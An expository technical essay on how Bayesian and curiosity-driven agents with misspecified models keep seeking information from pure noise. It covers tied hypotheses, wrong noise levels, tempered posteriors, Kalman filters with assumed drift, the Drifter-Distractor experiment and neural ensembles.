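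A stronger reply is that exact ties arise naturally when the world is pure noise. Suppose each of an agent's hypotheses is a rule that predicts the next flip with 75% confidence. One rule says that the next flip will be the same as the last, another that it will be different, and a third that it will match the flip before last. A fair coin has no pattern, so every such rule is right half the time in the long run, and all of them are 0.208 bits per flip from the truth. Each flip multiplies the odds between the first two rules by 3 or 1/3, as before. If all of an agent's hypotheses are rules like these, they will tie wherever the world is pure noise, and the agent will keep believing whichever rule has happened to predict best so far.

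Biologists have met such ties when reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA. Four species can be joined into two pairs in three ways. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a star tree, in which all four species split at the same time, and analysed it with software that considered only the three paired trees. The software also assumed that every site in the DNA changes at the same rate, while the simulated rates varied. Because of the symmetry between the species, the three trees were exactly equally wrong. In large data sets, the analysis gave nearly all the probability to one tree, but which tree varied between data sets. When they instead simulated DNA from a paired tree with one very short branch, that tree had an advantage over the other two, but the analysis still gave it less than 1% probability in a quarter of the data sets with 10,000 sites. Yang and Zhu suggest that this is a major reason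 why published trees so often have implausibly high probabilities.

A tie can produce endless information gain only if the tied hypotheses predict different things. If two of them differ only about events that never happen, as in another case that Kleijn and van der Vaart discuss, the observations don't change the odds between them, so there is no information to gain.

In very large classes of hypotheses, beliefs can fail to settle even when there is a single closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data with models of increasing complexity. The closest hypothesis was a simple one with plenty of prior probability, yet as the data grew, most of the belief went to more and more complex models that predicted badly. Their explanation is that with enough bad hypotheses, some always fit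 the data well by chance, so most of the belief is always on a bad one, though not always the same one. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart, whose conditions are considerably stricter than those needed for a correct model.

### A small prior on the fair coin

A simple remedy for the two-hypothesis coin is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with a prior of one in a million, and divide the rest equally between 1/4 and 3/4. A million to one is 19.9 bits, so if heads and tails stay level, the fair hypothesis becomes more probable than the other two combined after about 96 flips. In a real run, heads or tails will usually be ahead by then, which favors one of the wrong hypotheses for a while and typically delays the crossover to around flip 125. By that time, the agent's expected information gains from going back and forth between the two wrong hypotheses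 add up to about five bits. Soon afterwards, it permanently stops seeking information from the coin.

If the coin's true probability of heads is 3/4 after all, the extra hypothesis adds less than two millionths of a bit to the agent's total surprisal. If the coin is fair, the bounded-loss property that MIRI's essay describes guarantees that the agent never falls more than 20 bits behind a predictor that treated the coin as fair from the start. Without the extra hypothesis, the gap would keep growing.

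Other remedies address the false certainty but help an information-seeking agent less. Huggins and Miller recommend bagging, which means resampling the data many times, computing the beliefs for each sample and averaging them. With suitably small samples, the averaged belief in each of two tied hypotheses goes to 1/2. These beliefs reflect the evidence better, but an agent that used them to compute its expected gain would always expect 0.189 bits from the next flip, so the noise would attract it more.

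One can also fill the gap between the hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that for a coin with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, the problem disappears if the agent also considers every value in between. In general, though, an agent needs more than this to learn as fast as it would with a correct model. Its class of hypotheses has to contain every mixture of its members. A mixture is a process that picks one member at random for each observation, so an equal mixture of the coins 1/4 and 3/4 is a fair coin. For an ordinary curve-fitting model, the mixtures would include noise of almost any shape, which they consider impractical.

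Giving noise a prior probability has its own difficulties. For the evolutionary trees, it would mean giving some probability to the star tree. Yang and Zhu accept that this resolves the paradox, but biologists may not find it plausible that several species split at exactly the same moment, and the results depend heavily on how much probability the star tree gets. An information-seeking agent has less reason to worry about plausibility, because its noise hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly true. If the coin's real probability of heads is 0.51, the fair-coin hypothesis is only 0.0003 bits per flip from the truth, while the 3/4 hypothesis is 0.19 bits away. The agent therefore settles on the fair coin and stops watching, even though that hypothesis is slightly wrong.

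## Hypotheses with no randomness, or randomness of the wrong shape

The hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 are wrong about the fair coin, but both treat its flips as random. An agent's hypotheses can also contain no randomness, or randomness of the wrong size or shape. The worst of these cases for an information-seeking agent is a model class in which every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning it specifies how each flip will land.

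### A hidden pattern in every flip

Suppose each hypothesis is one infinite sequence of heads and tails, and the agent's prior treats all sequences as equally likely. Half of them start with heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the agent's belief in the sequences that start with tails drops to zero, and its belief in the rest doubles. Half of the remaining sequences have heads in second place, so the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip too, and that flip again rules out half of the remaining sequences and doubles the agent's belief in the rest.

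The agent predicts perfectly, giving every possible run of flips the same probability that a fair coin gives it. But each flip doubles the agent's belief in the sequences that match it, so the agent records an information gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit on every flip, forever. An agent whose only hypothesis is that the coin is fair makes the same predictions and gains no information.

Both agents' predictions for the flip have an entropy of one bit, and the agents differ only in how they divide up that uncertainty. If the hypothesis is "the coin is fair", knowing it leaves the whole bit unresolved, so there is nothing to learn. If the hypothesis is a specific sequence of flips, knowing it would settle the flip, so the whole bit counts as something to learn.

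In a sense the agent does learn something, because after 100 flips it knows how they landed. This would help it predict a replay of the same flips, but it doesn't help with new ones, because the surviving sequences differ on the next flip as much as ever. The limit on total information gain does not help here either, because the prior's entropy is infinite and each single sequence has a prior probability of zero.

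The same holds for any deterministic model class. P(o | h) is then either 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule divides the belief in each surviving hypothesis by P(o), and the realised information gain is −log₂ P(o). This is the surprisal, the reward that keeps a curious agent in front of a noisy TV. Leike and Hutter give separate formulas for what entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents maximise, and the two formulas are the same if every hypothesis is deterministic.

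Leike and Hutter also give two equivalent definitions of Solomonoff's prior, an idealised method of prediction. The first is the probability that a universal computer prints the observed data when its input is a stream of random bits. The second is a mixture of all the random processes that a computer can approximate in a certain sense. Suppose an agent predicts with this prior and watches a fair coin. If its hypotheses are the possible input streams, each one fixes the result of every flip, and the agent gains about one bit per flip for ever. If its hypotheses are the random processes, the fair coin is one of them, and with a suitable prior the gain dies out. An agent's information gain therefore depends on what the designer counts as a hypothesis as well as on the agent's predictions.

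A practical agent can hold only a finite list of rules. Suppose it has 1,024 deterministic rules with equal priors, one for each way the first ten flips can land. Each flip refutes half of the surviving rules and yields one bit. After ten flips, one rule is left and the agent has gained ten bits, which is all the uncertainty it started with. It is now certain how every later flip will land, so it expects to learn nothing more. If it leaves now, it never finds out that it is wrong. If it stays, it will see a flip that contradicts the last rule, on average at flip 12. The agent gave that outcome a probability of zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

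The designer decides what happens next. Grünwald and van Ommen quote the statistician A. P. Dawid, who advised treating such beliefs with suspicion and modifying or replacing them. But suppose that each time the rules fail, the program replaces them with 1,024 new ones that fit all the flips so far and differ about the next ten. Each new list predicts future flips no better than the last, yet the agent gains ten bits of information for roughly every twelve flips, indefinitely.

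Giving each rule a fixed error rate prevents the contradiction, but the rules are then all equally wrong about a fair coin, and the agent's beliefs drift among them as they did between 1/4 and 3/4. Letting the agent learn the error rate works better. A rule that is wrong half the time is equivalent to a fair coin, so the model class again includes the true process.

### The wrong amount of noise

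Most statistical models include noise, but its size may be wrong. Suppose an agent repeatedly measures a fixed quantity with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve. The true variance of the errors is σ², but the agent is sure that it is s². The agent starts with no opinion about the quantity.

After n measurements, the agent's belief about the quantity is a bell curve centred on their average, with variance s²/n. This width does not depend on how scattered the measurements are. The next measurement, y, moves the centre by (y − average)/(n + 1) and reduces the variance to s²/(n + 1). The standard formula for the KL divergence between two bell curves then gives

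realised gain = ½ × [ln(1 + 1/n) − 1/(n + 1) + n(y − average)² / (s²(n + 1)²)]

The result is in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. The first two terms come from the narrowing of the belief and nearly cancel, and the last comes from the movement of its centre. Both the new measurement and the average of the old ones contain errors, so (y − average)² is σ²(n + 1)/n on average. Putting this in gives

average realised gain = ½ × [ln(1 + 1/n) − 1/(n + 1) + σ²/(s²(n + 1))] ≈ σ²/(2ns²)

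The agent forecasts the gain by doing the same calculation with its own s² in place of σ². The variances cancel, so the forecast is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), whatever variance the agent assumes. The table gives both kinds of gain in bits.

| Measurements so far | Expected gain | Realised gain if the true variance is 1/4 of the assumed one | Realised gain if it is 4 times the assumed one | Realised gain if it is 100 times the assumed one |
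| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.27 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | 0.029 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.000072 | 0.000018 | 0.00029 | 0.0072 |

If the agent underestimates the noise, its realised gain is too high by the ratio of the true variance to the assumed one. But the gain still falls in proportion to 1/n, as in a correct model, rather than 1/√n, as for the tied coins. The agent's belief narrows on a schedule that the data cannot change. From the second measurement to the thousandth, an agent whose instrument has four times the assumed variance records about 19 bits, compared with 5 for an agent with the right variance. The first agent also becomes overconfident, and its 95% credible intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time.

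The expected gain is unaffected by this error only because the agent began with no knowledge of the quantity. Suppose instead that it already knows the quantity to within about one unit (a standard deviation of 1), and that it believes the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 10. It then expects half a bit from the first measurement, when it should expect 0.007 bits. Over all future measurements, the overestimate adds up to at most 3.3 bits. The reverse mistake can be worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent believes the figure is 10, it expects 0.007 bits from a measurement that would give half a bit, and it may never take that measurement.

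The agent can avoid both mistakes by treating the variance as unknown and estimating it from the scatter of the measurements. The problem is then realizable again, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every measurement.

### Noise that differs from place to place

A single variance cannot describe two different levels of noise. Suppose an agent measures two quantities equally often, with true noise variances of 0.02 and 1.98, but its model uses one variance for both. The estimate settles on the average, 1. With enough data, measuring the noisy quantity then yields roughly 99 times as much realised gain as measuring the quiet one. With a correct model, the two would yield the same gain. An agent that judged by its past gains would therefore be drawn to the noisier quantity, while one that judged by expected gain would treat both alike.

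Linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs, usually assumes equal noise everywhere. That assumption is the only thing wrong with the models in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, in which belief moved from a good simple hypothesis to bad complex ones. In the main experiment there are 50 inputs, but only the first four affect the output, each with a weight of 0.1. The agent chooses among 51 models, which use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Its prior favours the smaller models, though a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

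In the control version, every observation has a noise variance of 1/40, so the model class contains the truth. In the other version, the program tosses a fair coin before each observation. On heads, all the inputs and the output are exactly zero. On tails, the program generates an ordinary observation with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40, and the closest hypothesis is still the model with four inputs, the true weights and a variance of 1/40. This hypothesis predicts the average output as well as any method could. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly where it predicts.

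Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. In the control, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well. With the points at zero, it gave high probability to larger and larger models, made bad predictions and underestimated its errors. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times that of the closest hypothesis. They found the same pattern when they fitted polynomial curves to data whose true curve is a flat line. In their longer report, the most probable curve after 50 observations had a degree of about 50, the highest available.

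In these experiments, belief did return to the closest hypothesis with enough data, but it took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. In the control, the extra inputs made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that with an unlimited number of inputs the agent would probably never recover. They could not run that experiment and do not claim a proof, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that such a permanent failure can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

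### How disagreement stands in for noise

When all the inputs are zero, the weights have no effect, so hypotheses with very different weights make nearly the same prediction, but for other inputs their predictions differ. A blend of many such hypotheses therefore makes a narrow prediction at zero and a wider one everywhere else. The real noise follows the same pattern, with none at zero and plenty elsewhere. No single hypothesis can reproduce this pattern, because each has the same amount of noise for every input.

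The blend predicts better overall than the closest hypothesis. It gets the average output wrong away from zero and predicts worse there, but half of the data are at zero, where it predicts much better because its predictions are so confident. The large models gain belief, even though their weights are wrong, because their hypotheses can differ in more weights.

The blend gives the data a higher probability than the closest hypothesis does, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. In one run they plot, this lasted until about 100 observations. The bounded-loss property allows it, since that property limits how much worse the blend can do than any one hypothesis but not how much better. But if one of the agent's hypotheses were true, the blend would beat it by K bits with probability at most 2^−K. After about 90 observations, the blend was ahead of the closest hypothesis by more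 than 43 bits, which would then happen less than once in ten trillion times.

The information gain formula counts disagreement between hypotheses as uncertainty that more data could remove, but here some of the disagreement accounts for noise. An agent that used these beliefs to choose its next observation would expect to learn something at the noisy inputs and almost nothing at zero.

Grünwald and van Ommen did not test an information-seeking agent, but they did track a closely related quantity, which they call the mixability gap. It is the average surprisal of the agent's hypotheses, weighted by belief, minus the surprisal of the blend:

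gap = log₂ P(o) − Σ P(h) log₂ P(o | h) = Σ P(h) log₂ [P(h) / P(h | o)]

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. It is the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the observation, like realised information gain but with the two distributions swapped. In the plotted run, the gap was large until about 100 observations and then nearly vanished. The agent's beliefs kept changing a lot for as long as the blend imitated the noise.

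Grünwald and van Ommen also proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent is nearly sure in advance that its total gap will grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, they argue that the total actually grows like √n, the same rate as the information gain from 1/4 and 3/4. Their regression models do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is only a guide for those models.

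### Learning at a lower rate

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the agent learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power η before applying Bayes' rule:

new belief in h ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 1/2, evidence of three to one counts as about 1.7 to one. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

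Grünwald and van Ommen show why this can work. For a small enough η, the tempered beliefs are the same as the ordinary beliefs of an agent with a different set of hypotheses. Each original hypothesis has a counterpart in the new set, and the counterpart of the closest hypothesis is the true process. This makes the problem realizable, so the usual guarantees apply and the beliefs concentrate on the closest hypothesis. Learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

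The right value of η depends on the true process, so the agent has to find it from the data. An obvious method is to try several values and keep the one whose blended predictions do best. In the experiments this picked values near 1, because that is where the blend best imitates the uneven noise. The method that Grünwald and van Ommen use instead, called SafeBayes, works as follows:

1. Take 25 candidate values of η, from 1 down to 1/256.
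2. For each candidate, go through the data in order and compute the tempered beliefs from the observations so far.
3. Score the next observation by the surprisal one would get, on average, by drawing a single hypothesis from those beliefs and predicting with it alone.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest total score.

A second version of SafeBayes scores a single hypothesis whose parameters are averaged over the agent's beliefs. A single hypothesis can't benefit from disagreeing with the others, so the score is low only if the agent's beliefs favour hypotheses that are good by themselves.

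In the main experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a value near 0.4 after 100 observations. It quickly found the model with four inputs, and it needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach the same error. This is about as well as one could expect it to do, since half of the observations were uninformative zeros. Standard methods for choosing a model, including AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation, all had severe problems with the same data. In the control, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating.

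It is less clear how often real data cause this kind of trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to be nasty, and the effects were smaller when the easy points also had a little noise. They also report preliminary work by Rianne de Heide on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. In both cases the noise seemed to vary, ordinary updating fitted the noise, and SafeBayes predicted substantially better.

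### What a single power cannot repair

Grünwald and van Ommen expect objections from two sides. A strict Bayesian would say that Bayes' rule needs no additions, and a strict frequentist would say that one should not use it with a wrong model. They reply that people often use Bayesian methods successfully with models that are obviously wrong, so the strict Bayesian has to explain why this works and the strict frequentist has to offer a method that works better.

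Grünwald and van Ommen themselves point out, in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, that the η SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data even when the order means nothing. Grünwald proved in a 2012 paper that SafeBayes finds a good η, but only under restrictive conditions. One condition limits how strongly a single observation can favour one hypothesis over another, and models with bell-curve noise do not meet it.

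They suggest that SafeBayes can also serve as a warning, because a value well below 1 would mean the model is wrong. One of their own results makes this doubtful. In a regression that always used all 50 inputs, with a correct model and true weights drawn from the agent's own prior, SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4. These low values did little harm there, but anyone who took them as a warning would have rejected a correct model.

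In Jewson's review, SafeBayes is one of several ways to choose the power, and none has become the standard. Some researchers choose it to match the amount of information an experiment would provide if the model were right. Others compare the beliefs with results from resampled data, or choose the power so that 95% probability ranges contain the right value 95% of the time. Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving.

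According to the review, none of these methods can in general correct the agent's uncertainty about every parameter with a single power. For bell-curve noise, raising the likelihood to the power η changes beliefs about a quantity in the same way as dividing the assumed variance by η. If the agent assumes a variance of 1 for both the quantity with a noise variance of 0.02 and the one with 1.98, the first therefore needs a power of 50 and the second a power of about 0.5. Some newer methods avoid this problem by adjusting the uncertainty of each parameter separately.

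How much it helps an information-seeking agent to raise its likelihoods to a power η depends on what is wrong with its hypotheses. For the single instrument with the wrong variance, η = s²/σ² corrects the error exactly. For the fair coin with the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4, η = 1/2 would cut the realised gain over 10,000 flips from about 62 bits to about 31, but the total would still grow without limit. For deterministic hypotheses, η has no effect, because likelihoods of 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

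Tempering can make noise more attractive if the designer applies it only to the agent's beliefs. Tempered beliefs are wider, and for the instrument their variance is 1/η times as large. If the agent forecasts its next gain with the ordinary likelihood, it expects to narrow these beliefs faster than it will. With η = 0.4 and many measurements, the expected gain is 2.5 times what it should be. To avoid this, the designer has to use the same power in the forecast as in the update.

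A better model, where possible, is a more complete solution. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that anyone who looked at their data would probably have chosen one. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, though it may be harder to interpret and slower to compute. For the regression, letting the noise variance depend on the inputs would be enough. The agent could then learn that some inputs give noisy outputs, and it would no longer need wrong weights to account for them.

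## Wrong assumptions about change over time

An agent measuring a quantity it believes is fixed grows more certain with every reading, so the information it expects to gain falls towards zero, even if it is wrong about the size of the noise. But if the agent believes the quantity is changing, it treats old readings as out of date and always has a reason to take another. If the quantity is in fact constant and only the readings vary, the agent can keep seeking information from noise forever.

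### Tracking a moving quantity

The standard method for following a moving quantity through noisy readings is the Kalman filter. Suppose an agent reads the temperature of a tank once a minute. It assumes that the temperature drifts by a random amount with variance q between readings, and that each reading has a random error with variance r. Its belief about the temperature is a bell curve with mean m and variance V. For each new reading y, the filter takes four steps:

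1. Widen the belief to allow for drift since the last reading: P = V + q.
2. Compute the step size (engineers call it the Kalman gain): K = P / (P + r).
3. Move the mean by that fraction of the prediction error: new m = m + K × (y − m).
4. Narrow the belief: new V = (1 − K) × P.

If q is zero, K shrinks with every reading and the mean is the average of all the readings so far. If q is above zero, the narrowing in step 4 eventually equals the widening in step 1, so K stops falling. Engineers can then compute the final K in advance and keep it fixed. *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) describes this as a way to save computation.

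Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, derive the expected information gain of such an update. For a single quantity it is

expected gain = ½ log₂ (P / new V) = −½ log₂ (1 − K)

This formula does not include the values of the readings, so nothing the agent observes can lower the expected information gain. With K = 0.1, the agent expects 0.076 bits per reading, or 76 bits over 1,000 readings. An agent that assumes a constant temperature expects about 5 bits in total from all the readings after the first.

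Now suppose the temperature really is constant and the reading errors have a standard deviation of one degree. The table shows what agents with different assumptions about drift expect to gain and what they record, once K has settled.

| Step size K | Assumed drift per minute (degrees) | Expected gain per reading (bits) | Average realised gain per reading (bits) | Expected total over 1,000 readings (bits) |
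| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 500 |

The realised gain is a little lower than the expected gain because a constant temperature is easier to predict than a drifting one. But the agent's estimate stops improving early. With K = 0.1, it is typically off by 0.23 degrees no matter how long the agent watches, whereas a plain average of 1,000 readings would be off by 0.03.

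Catanach and Das also propose a way to judge a change of belief using a correct model. By that measure, each reading in this example is still worth 0.038 bits, because it reverses the widening of the belief that the assumed drift had just caused. The agent gets no closer to the truth over a full cycle of widening and narrowing.

An agent that assumes drift becomes less certain about the temperature with every minute it spends elsewhere, so it expects to learn more from its next reading. With K = 0.1, it expects 0.57 bits from that reading after 100 minutes away, so it keeps coming back. In contrast, the agent with two hypotheses about a fair coin kept the same odds while it was away from the coin.

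If the temperature did drift, these gains would be genuine, since the agent would have to keep relearning the current temperature. The limit on total information gain allows this because the hypotheses are whole histories of the temperature, and every minute adds something new to be uncertain about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an extreme case. If an agent seeks information about which face of a fair die is showing, every throw yields log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, even though its model of the die is correct. The gain would shrink toward zero if the agent sought information only about fixed properties of the process, such as the probability of each face.

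### Losing interest in something that really moves

Now suppose the temperature drifts by 0.105 degrees per minute, but the agent assumes it is constant. After 1,000 readings, the agent's estimate is typically wrong by about 1.9 degrees, because the agent gives the oldest reading as much weight as the newest. The agent believes its estimate is within about 0.03 degrees of the truth. It expects to gain 0.0007 bits of information from the next reading, about a hundredth of what it would expect with a correct filter.

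If the agent keeps watching, it records about 0.003 bits per reading, nearly five times what it expected. But an agent that compares expected gains will probably have switched to another source by then. Its uncertainty about the first source does not grow while it is away, so it has no reason to return.

### The Drifter-Distractor experiment

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, built a small test in which an agent has to tell change from noise. At each step, the agent chooses one of four numbers to read:

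- One is constant, with a value somewhere between −50 and 50.
- Two are distractors, which vary randomly around zero with a variance of 1.
- The drifter has no reading noise, but moves at every step by a random amount with a variance of 0.1, whether or not the agent reads it.

The agent aims to keep all four predictions accurate. A good agent reads the constant a few times, reads the distractors until it has learned their average, and then spends most of its time on the drifter.

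A separate simple learner for each number moves its prediction towards every reading by a fraction α of the error. This is step 3 of the Kalman filter with α in place of K. A learner with a constant α therefore treats its number as drifting forever, and it never stops updating on a distractor. No single value of α works for all four numbers, because α must be small for the distractors and large for the drifter.

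A separate program chooses what to read, favouring the numbers that have brought the most intrinsic reward but always giving every number some chance. Linke and colleagues compared 14 rewards, two of which are especially relevant here. Weight Change is the size of the latest change in the prediction. Bayesian Surprise approximates realised information gain. The simple learners have no probability distributions, so Linke and colleagues gave each prediction an approximate variance. To allow for drift, they made old readings count for less and never let this variance fall below 0.01.

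That floor has the same effect as assumed drift. Once the variance reaches the floor, the reward is 50 times the square of the change in the prediction. A learner with α = 0.1 would earn an average of about 0.53 per reading of a distractor for as long as the agent kept choosing it.

With constant step sizes, both rewards led the agent to spend too much time on the distractors. Some other rewards, including several based on the variance of the predictions, led it to the drifter, but they needed careful tuning. A reward based on how the average error changes over time produced the right behaviour with only one of the twelve window settings shown.

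Linke and colleagues then let each learner adjust its own step size using Autostep (Mahmood et al., 2012). Autostep compares each error with a running record of recent ones. If they have the same sign, the prediction is lagging behind, so α goes up. If the signs keep alternating, the learner is probably overshooting, so α goes down. On the distractors, α fell to a small value and the rewards fell with it. Bayesian Surprise kept its floor, but the predictions changed so little that this hardly mattered. Under both rewards, the agent came to prefer the drifter.

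With Autostep, errors were about half what they had been with constant step sizes, and the lowest average error was 0.108, under the Weight Change reward. Most of this improvement came from better learners rather than better choices of what to read, since a reward that led the agent to read all four numbers about equally often still reached 0.124. These are best cases, because Linke and colleagues report the settings that gave the lowest error, and the agent could not observe that error. The result for Weight Change did not depend much on how they tuned Autostep.

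In the first of two harder tests, the four numbers changed roles after 50,000 steps, and with Autostep both rewards still produced sensible behaviour. The second test had eight numbers, one of which stayed still for about 200 steps at a time and then jumped by about 10. Weight Change again gave the lowest error. Under Bayesian Surprise, the agent eventually read the jumping number almost all the time, and its overall error was higher than if it had chosen at random.

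Linke and colleagues suspect that their assumption of bell-curve variation was wrong for this number. The squaring probably contributed too, because a change of 5 counts for 25 times as much as a change of 0.2 under Weight Change, but 625 times as much when squared. The jumping number did need attention, so the agent was not simply chasing noise, but it neglected two other numbers that were drifting.

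### Learning how fast the world changes

Instead of assuming a drift rate, an agent could treat the rate as unknown, include zero among the possibilities and learn it from the data. Linke and colleagues suggest this themselves, though they think a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right model class. They say it is an open question how well an approximate version would work.

The reply works for the tank. Suppose the agent gives equal prior probability to a constant temperature and to the drift that leads to K = 0.1. If the temperature is constant, each reading eventually adds an average of 0.038 bits of evidence for constancy. After about 240 readings, the odds against drift typically reach 99 to 1, and the expected gain then falls much as it would for an agent that had assumed constancy from the start. Slower drifts take longer to rule out, but the agent also expects less information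 from them. After n readings, it can rule out only step sizes well above 1/n, so its expected gain still falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

However, the agent must also be able to learn how noisy the readings are. Suppose it is sure that their errors have a standard deviation of half a degree, when the true figure is one degree. The readings of the constant temperature then vary more than the agent can explain by noise, so it concludes that the temperature is moving. The drift rate that best fits the data gives K = 0.83, and the agent never stops expecting 1.27 bits from each reading. An agent that made the same mistake about the noise but assumed a constant temperature would still lose interest. The false drift appears only if the true noise variance is more than twice the assumed one, so a smaller mistake does no lasting harm.

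Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, found similar errors in simulations of human and animal learning. Their full model learns both the drift rate and the noise level, which it can tell apart because drift makes successive readings more alike and noise makes them less so. When Piray and Daw removed the part that learns the noise level, the model treated noise as change, and its step size rose with noise when it should have fallen. When they instead removed the part that learns the drift rate, the model treated change as noise.

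Some people appear to make the same mistakes. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people play a game in which they moved a bucket to catch coins from a hidden bird. The bird's movement was the drift, and wind added noise. On average, people used a larger step size when the bird moved more and a smaller one when there was more wind. But 349 clearly did the opposite for wind, and 315 did so for the bird's movement. Each person's step sizes came from only four blocks of play, so chance may account for some of these reversals. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports a worse average result from a different task, in which people increased their step size with more noise when real change was rare. These experiments measured how people updated their predictions,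 and do not show whether noise also attracted their attention.

### When real change arrives

An agent that has learned that nothing changes is slow to notice when something does. If the temperature jumps after 1,000 steady readings, a filter with K = 0.1 halves its error within 7 readings, but a plain average needs another 1,000. After the same 1,000 steady readings, the agent that weighs drift against constancy has about 34 bits of evidence against drift. If the temperature then starts to drift by 0.105 degrees per minute, the agent needs roughly 100 readings to offset that evidence. After 100,000 steady readings, it would need nearly 1,000.

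The agent can respond faster if it always gives some probability to the temperature starting to move again, because it then never becomes extremely certain that nothing will change. But this also means it always expects to learn a little from the next reading, even when the temperature is constant, so it never completely loses interest in noise.

Autostep involves a similar compromise. A setting κ controls how fast it adapts, and one reading can multiply the step size α by at most e^κ. With κ = 0.01, the lowest non-zero value that Linke and colleagues tried, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 takes at least 460 readings. With κ = 0.1, the highest, it takes at least 46. Autostep also takes time to recognise noise. When a learner estimates a constant from noisy readings, a negative correlation between one error and the next is evidence that it is overshooting. That correlation is only −α/2, so the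 evidence gets weaker as α shrinks. Linke and colleagues saw this delay when agents with Autostep stayed on the distractors for longer than the best agents with constant step sizes.

All these methods need fresh readings, which an agent can't get from something it has stopped observing. Linke and colleagues had their agent occasionally read every number, which is easy with four numbers but harder when the agent has to travel to take a reading. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to agents that move around, again with Weight Change as the reward. These rewards keep changing as the predictions improve, and they may never fall to zero if the learner is too small to represent its world. McLeod and colleagues therefore have the agent learn where its actions lead separately from what rewards it currently gets there. When the rewards change,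 the agent has to relearn only the rewards, and they proved that this speeds up learning.

Recent work has not settled how well intrinsic rewards work in changing environments. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (Vieira, 2026) proposes a curiosity method for such environments and reports competitive results on two standard control tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. But the rules of these tasks normally stay the same, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles change.

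Belikov doubts that an agent can solve the problem by itself, and suggests giving it a limited supply of energy so that it can't stay in one place. Belikov is too pessimistic about constant quantities hidden in noise, since an agent that can learn both the drift rate and the noise level loses interest in them. The proposal would also do little for an agent with a fixed assumption of drift. The agent would have to leave the noise to find energy, but by the time it had recharged, it would expect to learn even more from going back.

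## Neural world models with limited capacity

The agents in the Drifter-Distractor experiment kept a single number for each thing they predicted. A deep agent predicts camera images with a neural network that may have millions of weights, and every setting of those weights is a hypothesis. Bayes' rule defines the right posterior over these settings, but nobody can compute it for a network this large. Engineers therefore replace it with something they can compute, commonly disagreement among several networks or learning progress. Agents that use either one can ignore noise under the right conditions, but those conditions may fail if the network is too small for its world.

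### A few networks in place of a posterior

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. The agent's reward for an action is the variance of the networks' predictions. Where data are scarce, the predictions tend to differ, so the reward is high. It falls as the predictions converge with more data.

In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) set out the approximations that connect this reward to information gain. They treat the M networks as the only hypotheses, each with probability 1/M, and assume that prediction errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere. The information gain is then how much an observation would reveal about which network is the true process. It is at most log₂ M bits, or 1.58 bits for three networks and 2.32 for five. One detailed observation can provide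 all of this information, so they adjusted the formula to leave some reward for the later steps of a plan.

This limit does not apply over the agent's lifetime, because the agent never uses Bayes' rule to choose among the networks. It retrains all of them on the new data, which gives it M new hypotheses. The program that kept replacing its refuted rules about a fair coin did much the same, and it kept gaining information forever. So an agent with an ensemble stops seeking noise only if its networks come to agree on it.

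Networks can agree in their predictions of noise even though noise is unpredictable. The best prediction of a random pixel for a network trained to minimise squared error is the pixel's average brightness. When all the networks have converged to that average, their disagreement is zero, although each is wrong about every frame.

A constant step size can prevent this. If each network is as simple as the learners in the Drifter-Distractor experiment, uses a step size of 0.1, and trains on its own samples of the noise, the variance of the networks' predictions settles at about 5% of the variance of the noise.

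Limited capacity can also keep the networks disagreeing. Suppose a room has two lamps that flash in different fixed rhythms, and each network can learn only one rhythm. Half of the networks learn the first lamp's rhythm and predict 1/2 for the second lamp, while the others do the reverse. The two solutions are equally good, like the two wrong hypotheses about the fair coin, so more data will not make the networks agree. The agent keeps getting a reward for watching lamps that its networks will never predict any better.

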